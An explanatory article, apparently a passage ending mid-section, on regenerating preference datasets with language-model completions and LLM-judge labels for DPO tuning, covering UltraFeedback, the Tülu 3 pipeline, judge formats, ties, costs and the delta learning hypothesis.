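# Regenerating preference datasets with language models: synthetic completions, judge labels and what they do for preference tuning

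## Preference data, preference tuning and what regeneration replaces

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two answers, one marked as better. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning comes next and trains the model on the answer pairs so that it comes to favour answers like the better ones. Developers use this method because people cannot state what they want exactly enough for a model to be optimised for it directly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data a "proxy signal" for what people want.

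Language models now write most of the answers, called completions, in preference datasets, and in many datasets they also choose which completion is preferred. To regenerate an old dataset, a developer keeps its prompts, has current models write new completions, and uses a language model or a fixed rule to decide which is preferred. Researchers disagree about how best to do this and about whether to remove people from the labelling at all.

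A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen completion and a rejected one. For the prompt "In one sentence, why is the sky blue?", the chosen completion might be "Air scatters blue light much more strongly than red, so blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky." The rejected one might be "The sky is blue because it reflects the oceans. Oceans cover most of the Earth, and water is blue." The rejected completion gets the physics wrong and exceeds the one-sentence limit. The pair records only which completion was preferred, without labeling these faults or measuring how much better the chosen completion is (the quality gap).

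The preference order between responses can come from paid annotators, volunteers or an LLM judge. Volunteers supply it on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user sends one instruction to two anonymous models and rates which response is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early use of such AI feedback, trained a relatively harmless assistant using a short list of written principles instead of human labels for harms.

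Human annotators often disagree, so their labels are an imperfect standard for judging a machine's. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two human-labelled datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Most of these disagreements stemmed from factors such as verbosity or an underspecified prompt, and comparatively few from plain error.

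### From pairs to a tuned model

The older method uses a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. Developers train it on the preference pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Applied to the difference in scores, $\sigma$ gives the modelled probability that a labeller prefers the chosen answer, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.88 when the chosen answer leads by two points. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

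Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the reinforcement-learning problem has a known best solution, in which the tuned model's probability for an answer equals the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Turned around, that equation gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The prompt term is hopeless to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What is left goes into the reward-model loss:

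$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_c) - m(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad m(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

This is the loss for one pair, and training minimises its average over the dataset. $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after the pair's prompt, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it was before tuning. The log ratio $m(y)$ is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for $y$, and it measures how far training has moved the model towards or away from that answer. The constant $\beta$ scales the log ratios. In the underlying reinforcement-learning problem, it sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference.

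When training starts, the two models are identical, so both log ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, scaled by a weight for each pair. This weight starts at one half, approaches one for pairs that the model has moved in the wrong order, and approaches zero for pairs that it already separates well. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, training without the weight could make the model degenerate.

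In practice the chosen answer often does not become more likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, which can grow while both scores fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen answer loses probability during training and some third answer gains it. The third answer may be a harmless paraphrase or the opposite of what the developer wanted. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes", and when the team used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The effect is worst when the model's internal representations of the two answers are similar, so such answers make poor training pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling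 Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also treats the fall in both probabilities as common, and adds that in a single training step an answer gains probability when its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the current model's implied chance.

Length causes a different problem. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, the word-pieces in which a model reads and writes. If tuning raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, an answer of 50 tokens gains 0.5 and an answer of 600 tokens gains 6, though the model has changed no more per token in the second case. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, a related method that does without a reference model, found that training on such sums produced longer answers of lower quality. The length-normalised form of DPO divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in its answer, written $|y|$:

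$$\ell_{\text{norm}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{m(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{m(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right]\right)$$

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) adopted length-normalised DPO in *Tülu 3*, which describes a family of openly documented language models. They hoped it would also reduce the preference for long answers that both human and machine labellers show. In their trials on one fixed dataset, a starting model with an average benchmark score of 55.7 ended at 55.2 with standard DPO and at 57.3 with the best length-normalised run. The comparison was uneven, since they list one setting for standard DPO and six for the length-normalised form. The worst length-normalised run is more informative. It used a smaller $\beta$ and three passes over the data instead of one, and it ended at 46.8. Settings alone changed the score by ten points, which is a reason for caution when two datasets differ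 by one or two.

### Prompts, completions and labels

In the original DPO recipe, the model wrote both answers in each pair itself before it was tuned. Such completions are called on-policy, and completions from any other model are off-policy. But the DPO loss can be computed for any pair of answers, whoever wrote or ranked them, so developers can also train on pairs from elsewhere or replace parts of a dataset.

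A preference dataset consists of prompts, completions and labels, any of which can be replaced. Each label ranks two particular completions, so it no longer applies if either completion changes, and new completions always require new labels. Relabelling replaces only the labels, while regeneration replaces the completions as well. Comparing an original dataset with its regenerated version therefore tests two changes at once, and if the regenerated version does better, the comparison doesn't show whether the new completions or the new labels made the difference.

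In an early example of regeneration, Meng and colleagues took the prompts of UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, and had the model they were about to tune write five new completions for each. A scoring model then rated the five, and the highest-rated became the chosen answer and the lowest-rated the rejected one. They wanted the training texts to be closer to what the model itself writes. They also changed the labels by using a stronger scoring model for the ranking, which gave markedly better results.

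Regenerating a preference dataset mostly replaces text written by language models rather than by people. HelpSteer2 counts as a human dataset, but people wrote only 5.9 per cent of its answers and language models wrote the rest (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). People did supply the labels, so regenerating HelpSteer2 replaces human labels with a machine's, and mostly replaces older machine text with newer machine text. Regenerating UltraFeedback replaces one machine's labels with another's. A regenerated dataset that outperforms UltraFeedback has not outperformed human data, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback from the start.

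Replacing the completions can help because the chosen answer in a pair, though better than the rejected one, may still be worse than what the model in training would write unaided. This becomes more likely as the dataset ages. The models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers included GPT-4, but also Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, which were weak even in 2023. Lambert and colleagues found that their own preference data beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on an 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points on a 70-billion-parameter one. They suspect that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models less capable than it already was, but they did not test this separately.

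Wang and colleagues likewise argue that older preference datasets need updating as models improve. Their reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while the same base model trained on the earlier HelpSteer dataset scored 66.1. Stronger models wrote the answers in HelpSteer2, but the team also used at least three annotators per answer instead of one, so the newer answers may not explain the whole gain. Regenerated data also becomes outdated, and the Tülu 3 data already relies on old models from 2024.

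### Recurring datasets and benchmarks

Four datasets come up again and again in this research.

- UltraFeedback, from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, has 63,967 prompts with four completions each from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings.
- HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts with two answers each and ratings from human annotators.
- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with labels from four human annotators.
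- The Tülu 3 preference mix has 271,409 pairs in its version for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 in the version for the 70-billion one; GPT-4o, acting as judge, labelled most of them.

Five benchmarks supply most of the scores.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, consists of grade-school maths problems. A program compares the final number with the known answer.
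- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has around 500 prompts with instructions that code can check, such as "write in more than 400 words".
- TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The Tülu 3 team used its multiple-choice version, which has an answer key.
- RewardBench 2 tests reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must give the one right completion a higher score than three wrong ones. Two language models helped to decide which completions count as factually accurate, but no judge takes part in the scoring.
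- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and the score is the share of wins after a correction for length.

Cui and colleagues included the TruthfulQA questions among UltraFeedback's prompts, so a model tuned on the original dataset has already been trained on the test questions. The Tülu 3 team used a version of the dataset without those questions.

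Only AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge for its scores, and those scores need the most careful interpretation. Dubois and colleagues found that response length strongly affects the judge's verdicts. One GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9 per cent when they asked it to be concise and 64.3 per cent when they asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the verdicts partly from the difference in length, then set that difference to zero. The correction narrowed the range to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent, but it does not address other biases. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, GPT-4o labelled most of the Tülu 3 mix, and GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, scores AlpacaEval 2. A model tuned on either dataset may therefore win on AlpacaEval 2 partly because the labeller and the judge rate the same features highly.

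## The case for a model pool and an LLM judge

UltraFeedback and most of the Tülu 3 preference mix come from the same kind of pipeline. For each prompt, a program picks a few language models from a larger set, the model pool, and each writes an answer. An LLM judge rates the answers, and a fixed rule turns the ratings into a preference pair. Supporters of this design think it can take almost any collection of prompts and produce better preference data than previously existed for them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still describes a model pool followed by a judge as the usual way to make synthetic preference data.

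The oldest argument for using a model pool and an LLM judge is scale. Cui and colleagues wrote that human preference datasets were either small or confined to particular tasks because money, time and annotators' knowledge limited them. A language model can rate far more answers than people can, and the labels can improve when developers release stronger models. Lambert writes that within a year or two of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, language models had become far better than people at producing the answers as well.

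Supporters also value an LLM judge's consistency, since it applies one written rubric to every answer, whereas each human annotator interprets the instructions in their own way. The publisher Manning, in its summary of a chapter on synthetic data, offers the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, and synthetic labels the reverse. If that is right, it limits the argument from scale, because random errors tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but one judge's bias recurs in every batch.

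Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of three student annotators on 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60 per cent of the time, which is close to the roughly 56 per cent agreement among the students themselves. (Ties counted as a third option, so guessing would give 33 per cent.) GPT-4 did worse on coding, maths and logic, where its verdicts differed from the students'. An expert worked out the correct answers to those questions, and the results were close to the students' verdicts but not to GPT-4's.

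A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's ratings gives firmer evidence that machine labels contain information about human preferences. Across four human-labelled datasets, it picked the answer people had preferred 66.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so it still got about one comparison in three wrong. On WebGPT, a dataset that neither it nor most of the competing open models had trained on, it scored 65.1 per cent, against 62.6 for the best competitor.

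### UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues released UltraFeedback in 2023, and later pipelines mostly adjust its steps. The prompts came from six public collections. The team took 20,000 at random from ShareGPT, a set of user-shared ChatGPT conversations, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, two sets of machine-written instructions. They added all of TruthfulQA and the training questions from FalseQA, which rest on false premises. The rest came from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. TruthfulQA and FLAN have reference answers, which make it easier for a judge to tell whether the confidence expressed in a completion was justified.

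For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 17. Of the 17, three were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard), ten belonged to the LLaMA family and four came from elsewhere. The team deliberately included several sizes of the same model, such as LLaMA-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that the same style would appear in both better and worse answers. If every answer in a certain style came from one strong model, a model trained on the data could learn the style instead of the quality.

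The models also received different instructions. Before each answer, the pipeline added a randomly chosen principle to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's text. The researchers wrote a few principles by hand, and GPT-4 expanded each into ten more. One principle called for helpful and engaging content, another for marking doubt with words such as "perhaps", and a third for ending with a confidence percentage. This made the answers more varied. However, two answers to the same prompt can differ because of their hidden instructions as well as the models that wrote them, and a chosen answer may end with a confidence score that no user requested.

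GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each aspect, GPT-4 received the prompt, all four answers and a description of each score, and it had to give a reason for each rating. In one example from the dataset, a user asks when to take vitamin D. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave Falcon-40B's answer a 3, its own answer a 4, and the answers from LLaMA-2-70B and the much smaller UltraLM-13B a 5 each. It faulted the two lower-rated answers, which were also the shortest, for lack of detail. In separate calls, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score out of ten.

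UltraFeedback thus holds ratings and critiques, and its users have to build the pairs themselves. The version from a team at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, used in *SP^2DPO* (2026), takes the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and draws the rejected one at random from the other three. A version by Argilla, a maker of data-labelling tools, uses the average of the four aspect ratings, according to Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*. Two studies that both report training on UltraFeedback may therefore have used different labels. Either conversion also reduces several judgements to one label. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, observes that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, a single label has to favour one over the other.

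Researchers still follow the protocol with newer models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 16,000 UltraFeedback prompts, generated answers with four Qwen models of between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-5-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5 on four aspects.

### The Tülu 3 pipeline

Lambert and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's design for Tülu 3 but replaced most of its parts. They started with prompts the model had already seen in supervised fine-tuning, then added unused prompts from the same sources and some from elsewhere, including the cleaned UltraFeedback prompts. In their tests, unused prompts worked slightly better than reused ones, and the best mix included both.

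For each prompt, the pipeline draws four writers at random from an updated pool of models. The team moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, added recent strong models, and found open replacements for models that had become inaccessible, such as WizardLM. The finished pool has 22 outside models. GPT-4o is the only proprietary one, and the rest include four sizes of Qwen2.5, three of InternLM2.5, two of Gemma 2 and several Llama and Mistral models. The pool also includes Falcon-7B and two MPT models, all from 2023. Weak writers are useful because the pipeline needs worse answers as well as better ones, but if all four writers are weak, the chosen answer will be weak too.

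For some prompts, the team also used on-policy completions, with the Tülu model writing one answer and outside models writing the others. They report that this improved the tuned model.

GPT-4o rates the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The rating prompts, which the team adapted from UltraFeedback, define the scale separately for each aspect:

- Helpfulness runs from severely incorrect to both accurate and in-depth. The rubric also counts it in an answer's favour if it avoids padding and repetition.
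- Instruction-following runs from irrelevant to full compliance with the task and its restrictions.
- Honesty measures whether the answer's confidence fits its accuracy. A confident and entirely wrong answer gets 1, a correct but hesitant one 4, and a correct and confident one 5.
- Truthfulness runs from entirely unreliable to free of invented or contradictory claims.

Correctness affects three of these four scales, so a factual error can lower an answer's helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness ratings together, while a missed formatting request mainly lowers one rating. Because the pipeline takes the plain mean of the four ratings, accuracy has more weight than a list of four equal aspects suggests. The template also asks for each rating before the reason for it. A language model generates text in order, so the reason cannot change the rating.

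The pipeline picks the answer with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and draws the rejected one at random from the answers with a lower mean. The final mixes combine eight sets of pairs.

| Source of the prompts | Pairs | 8B mix | 70B mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning prompts, with an on-policy answer | 19,444 | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning prompts, off-policy answers only | 96,911 | yes | yes |
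| Tülu 2 prompts with an added constraint | 65,530 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts that contain a constraint | 10,792 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts already used in fine-tuning | 17,207 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts not used before | 82,783 | no | yes |
| UltraFeedback prompts, cleaned | 41,635 | yes | yes |
| Persona instruction-following prompts | 19,890 | yes | no |
| Total | | 271,409 | 334,302 |

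WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On-policy pairs make up 7 per cent of the mix for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6 per cent of the mix for the larger model, so both mixes are still mainly off-policy.

The persona pairs did not need a judge. The team had GPT-4o relax one constraint in an instruction that had several, then used an answer to the relaxed instruction as the rejected answer to the original. For example, if the original asks for an eight-line poem without the letter "z", a poem written for a version that allows "z" can serve as the rejected answer.

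An answer labeled "chosen" may still fail to follow the prompt. Lambert and colleagues generated more than 66,000 extra pairs for prompts with constraints that code can verify, then ran that code on the chosen answers. Only about 26,000 pairs passed, so in roughly three cases out of five, the answer that GPT-4o had rated best of four did not do what the prompt asked. Perhaps none of the four did, or perhaps the judge overlooked the failure. Using only the verified pairs raised the IFEval score by just one point and slightly lowered the average across benchmarks, so the team kept the unverified set. IFEval also favors this data, because the added constraints come from the same list of constraint types as the benchmark's.

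Lambert and colleagues also built preference data from invented maths and coding prompts. Neither set improved the skill it targeted, and both slightly lowered the average score, which is further evidence against the claim that the pipeline works on any prompt set. The main result in the pipeline's favour is that regenerated versions of three existing datasets beat the originals.

### From four answers to one pair

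An invented example shows what the rule keeps and what it throws away. Suppose the prompt is "In at most 40 words, explain why leap years exist and give the date of the extra day." Four models answer:

- A: "The Earth takes about 365 and a quarter days to go round the Sun, but our calendar counts only 365. Every four years the spare quarters add up to one whole day, so we add 29 February to keep the calendar and the seasons in step."
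- B: "I think a year is really about a quarter of a day longer than 365 days. The extra day every four years probably makes up for that and keeps the calendar in line with the seasons."
- C: "A year lasts slightly longer than 365 days, perhaps by an hour, so every four years the calendar needs an extra day."
- D: "February is the shortest month, so it sometimes gets another day."

Answer A is right but runs six words over the limit. B is right too, though it hedges and omits the date. C gets the surplus wrong, since it is nearly six hours a year, and D misses the reason altogether. The judge might rate them like this:

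| Answer | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

A has the highest mean and becomes the chosen answer. B, C and D all have lower means, so each has a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected answer. If C is drawn, the dataset gains one pair, made up of the prompt with A as chosen and C as rejected. The pair doesn't show that A led by 1.25 points or that A broke the word limit.

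The rejected answer that is drawn affects what the model learns from the pair. A beats D by 2.25 points, and that pair mostly rewards a correct explanation. A beats B by only half a point, and both explanations are correct, so that pair rewards including the date, but also a confident tone and an answer that is too long. A pipeline that always rejected the lowest-rated answer would pair A with D every time. This would give a wider quality gap, but the model would never train on a close comparison. Another version of UltraFeedback from Argilla keeps all three pairs with A as chosen. For their reward model, Cui and colleagues also compared the losing answers with one another, which gives up to six pairs per prompt.

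### What the judge sees, and how many judges

A pipeline can show the judge each answer alone, ask it to pick the best of several, or have it score them all in one prompt. Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, compared these formats using six judge models and a set of human verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

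Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the judge and the human agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Chance agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

Every judge did worst when it scored each answer alone. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.249 that way, 0.372 when it picked the better answer directly, and between 0.382 and 0.401 when it scored the answers together. Arif and colleagues think a judge with nothing to compare an answer to has to set its scale anew each time. Joint scoring was also best for most of the other judges, though the smallest Llama model did slightly better when it picked the better answer directly. UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 use joint scoring, but the Tülu 3 system prompt includes an instruction to treat the texts as independent and evaluate them separately, even though they appear side by side.

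In the UltraFeedback experiments, Cui and colleagues found that a reward model did better with averaged aspect ratings than with GPT-4's single overall score, by 65.2 to 62.0 per cent on WebGPT, and they recommend aspect ratings on that basis. But GPT-4 gave the aspect ratings with all four answers in view and the overall scores one answer at a time, so either difference could explain the gain. The kappa figures suggest that seeing the answers together accounts for at least part of it.

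Joint scoring also rates every answer in one call, and the developer can decide later how to turn the ratings into pairs. Direct comparison gives only a winner, so ranking several answers takes several calls.

The evidence that several judges are better than one is thin. Arif and colleagues tried every possible jury from their six models. On FairEval, a set of 80 examples, the best jury reached a kappa of 0.428, against 0.389 for the best single judge. On PandaLM-Eval, no jury matched GPT-4o alone, which scored 0.688. The jury that did best on MT-Bench scored only 0.273 on FairEval. Six models make 57 possible juries, and the best of 57 will often beat the best of six by luck, especially on 80 examples. Arif and colleagues chose GPT-4o as a single judge because it was more consistent across datasets. Lambert and colleagues, who had found little difference between five judges, also chose GPT-4o,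 partly because it was cheap and easy to use.

Several judges may be more useful for measuring how much better one answer is than for picking the winner. *SP^2DPO* uses several language models, each with several versions of the prompt, to estimate the quality gap between the two answers in a pair. It combines their estimates to give each pair its own $\beta$ in the DPO loss, so training treats a narrow win differently from a clear one but otherwise proceeds as usual.

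### Ties

The mean of four whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can take only 17 values, so some answers will tie. UltraFeedback could yield six pairs per prompt, or 383,802 in total, but Cui and colleagues trained their reward model on 340,025. Ties probably explain most of the missing 11 per cent.

Tülu 3 avoids the problem on the rejected side by drawing only from answers with a lower mean rating. An early version of distilabel, an open-source tool from Argilla, took the highest-rated answer as chosen, drew the rejected one from all the others, and by default discarded the prompt if the two ratings were equal. If two answers tied for first place and two were clearly worse, it would discard the prompt in one draw out of three, even though usable pairs existed. The tool could also be set to keep ties, or to always reject the lowest-rated answer, which loses a prompt only when all its answers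 tie.

Discarding ties removes the prompts on which the judge scored every model's completion as equally good or equally bad. As the pool becomes stronger, more easy prompts will end in ties, and the remaining data will lean towards prompts on which the models differ.

### When the tuned model writes every answer

Some developers skip the pool and, like Meng and colleagues, use a reward model to rank only the tuned model's own answers. The chosen answer can then be no better than the best of those attempts. A pool can supply an answer that the model would not have produced.

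The sorting is a weak point of this recipe. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that reward models score noisily and do badly on tasks unlike their training data. In their alternative, iterative pairwise ranking, an LLM judge compares the first two candidates, then the winner with the third, and so on until one remains. If the answers in the leap-year example came in the order C, A, D, B, then A would beat C, D and B in turn. That takes three comparisons instead of the six needed to compare every pair. With the five candidates the researchers used, it takes four instead of ten. The rejected answer comes from the same kind of search for the weakest candidate.

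The shortcut assumes that if the judge favours A over B and B over C, it also favours A over C. It also assumes that the judge's verdict does not depend on which answer comes first. If either assumption fails, the winner can change with the order of the candidates.

Chen and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write five answers to each. They built one dataset with the reward model ArmoRM and others with their own method, then tuned the same Llama model on each dataset with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the model won 47.6 per cent of comparisons before tuning, 58.1 per cent after tuning on ArmoRM's pairs, and 73.1 per cent after tuning on pairs from a 70-billion-parameter judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder technical queries, it scored 79.9 with ArmoRM's pairs and 80.5 with the judge's.

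A gain of 15 points on one test and less than one on the other is weak evidence of a general improvement in the data. Both scores came from Mixtral-8x7B, an LLM judge that compared two answers at a time, much as the ranking method does. The large gain may therefore partly reflect the similarity between how the researchers sorted the data and how they scored the result. Their case looks stronger outside general chat, although the evidence is still agreement between one language model and another. On questions from PubMed, a medical literature database, Mixtral's choices matched the iterative ranking on 83 per cent of pairs and ArmoRM's on only 59 per cent, little better than chance.

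Pairwise ranking also takes more compute. A reward model needs one quick pass per answer, while this method runs a large language model several times for each prompt. Chen and colleagues list this compute requirement as the method's main limitation.

### The steps in distilabel

In current versions of distilabel, the whole pipeline is a chain of ready-made components. Argilla's tutorial *Generate a preference dataset* uses the tool to build a small version, with two models that write completions and one that judges them.

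| Step | Component | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Load the prompts | `LoadDataFromHub` | One row per instruction |
| Write the answers | `TextGeneration`, once with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and once with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Two separate answers |
| Collect them | `GroupColumns` | Both answers in one list, with their authors |
| Rate them | `UltraFeedback`, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as judge | A rating and a reason for each answer |
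| Build the pair | `FormatTextGenerationDPO` | Chosen and rejected answers, with authors and ratings |

In the tutorial's test run, the judge scores two answers to a question about the capital of Spain, giving "Madrid" a 5 and "Barcelona" a 1. The last step then labels "Madrid" as chosen. A user would regenerate an old dataset by loading its prompts into the first component, and would update the pool or the judge by changing a model's name.

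In the tutorial, the judge gives a single overall rating instead of four aspect ratings. This requires fewer calls but makes ties more likely, because only five scores are possible. Another component sends the answers to an interface where people can label them. Argilla treats this step as optional but advises users to look at their data, and warns that poor data will make the model worse.

### What it costs

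Public figures on cost are scarce, and the two given here are too rough to use for budgeting. Lambert estimated in his newsletter Interconnects in 2024 that Meta had probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on human preference data for the final Llama 3.1 models. He based this on figures for Llama 2 and on rumours. *The Economics of Alignment*, an undated personal blog post that cites work from 2025, puts human labels at between $0.30 and $0.67 per pair and claims an elevenfold saving from machine labels.

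The LLM judge's workload is easier to estimate. In UltraFeedback, the average prompt has 185 tokens and the average answer 305, so a judge reads about 1,400 tokens to see one prompt with four answers. Rating four aspects takes four such calls, or about 5,600 tokens per prompt. That reading alone would cost $0.30, the lower of the blog's two figures for human annotation, if the judge model's price were about $53 per million tokens. The real break-even price is lower, because the rubrics, the judge's written reasons and the generation of the four answers add to the cost. But the ratings can yield up to six pairs, while the human fee covers only one.

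Excluding the persona pairs, the smaller Tülu 3 mix has about 250,000 prompts, so rating the answers still took about a million GPT-4o calls, four per prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* aims to make better use of each label. Many models answer every prompt, and a reward model predicts how good each answer is and how uncertain that prediction is. The pipeline uses these predictions to select one pair per prompt, and the judge labels only that pair. Each new batch of labels improves the reward model's later predictions.

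Machine labels are cheaper than human ones but have not fully replaced them. In his course slides, Lambert says that synthetic data has largely displaced human data for the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, but that the picture for preference data is mixed. Academic studies find that machine preferences perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

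## The case for a built-in quality gap instead of a judge

DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so a developer who already knows which of two models writes better answers may not need a judge. A large model usually writes better answers than a small one from the same family, so the large model can write every chosen answer and the small model every rejected one. Labelling with a fixed model pair gets some pairs wrong, because the small model sometimes writes the better answer. But it requires nothing beyond generating the text, and its supporters think neither model has to be better than the one being trained.

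Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make the fullest case for this view. "Delta" is their word for the quality gap. Write $\mu(x,y)$ for the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. According to the hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$, that meet two conditions:

- The chosen answer is no better than what the model in training already writes, so supervised fine-tuning on it makes the model worse or, at best, does not help.
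- Preference tuning on the pair still improves the model, and takes it beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist. Not every pair with a gap will help, and some that Geng and colleagues tried did harm.

### Weak answers that help a stronger model

Their pilot study used UltraFeedback-Weak, which they made by removing every answer in UltraFeedback from a model with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1,100. This excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B. The highest-rated of the 14 remaining models, Vicuna-33B, had a rating of 1,091. The researchers tuned two Llama 3 models with ratings of 1,103 and 1,176, so every chosen answer came from a model weaker than the one being trained. They trained each Llama model once on the chosen answers alone and once on the pairs with DPO.

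| Average of eight benchmarks | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The larger model lost 7.8 points when it imitated the chosen answers and gained 0.6 when it learned to prefer the same answers to worse ones. On IFEval, its score fell from 78.2 to 59.9 with imitation and rose to 81.1 with DPO. The DPO gains are still about 1.0 and 0.6 points without TruthfulQA, whose questions are among UltraFeedback's prompts. The pilot still used GPT-4 as a judge, since its ratings determined which answer in each pair was the chosen one.

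In a second experiment, the researchers controlled the gap exactly by defining quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. When asked to use bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three sections lowered that to 4.4. DPO with three-section answers as chosen and two-section answers as rejected raised the average to 81.1, and the tuned model turned nearly every word into a heading. When the labels were reversed, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers had three sections, the average barely changed.

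The heading experiment strongly supports the hypothesis, since the model went far beyond anything in its training data. It is also a reason for caution, because DPO amplified the feature that separated the two answers well past the point of usefulness and would do the same with a feature nobody intended to teach.

The third experiment used ordinary answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so its training data contained no answers better than its own. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. This gain is small, but DPO alone did not produce it, because the same training with reversed labels lowered the average to 63.2. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

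### Two small models against a pool and GPT-4o

For their main test, Geng and colleagues tried to match the Tülu 3 preference data without using any model above 3 billion parameters to write or label answers. They used the same prompts, with duplicates removed, and the same 8-billion-parameter starting model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every chosen answer and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct every rejected one. The 3B model averaged 57.5 on 11 benchmarks, about level with the starting model's 57.2. GPT-4o rated the 3B model's answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the chosen answers in the Tülu 3 data.

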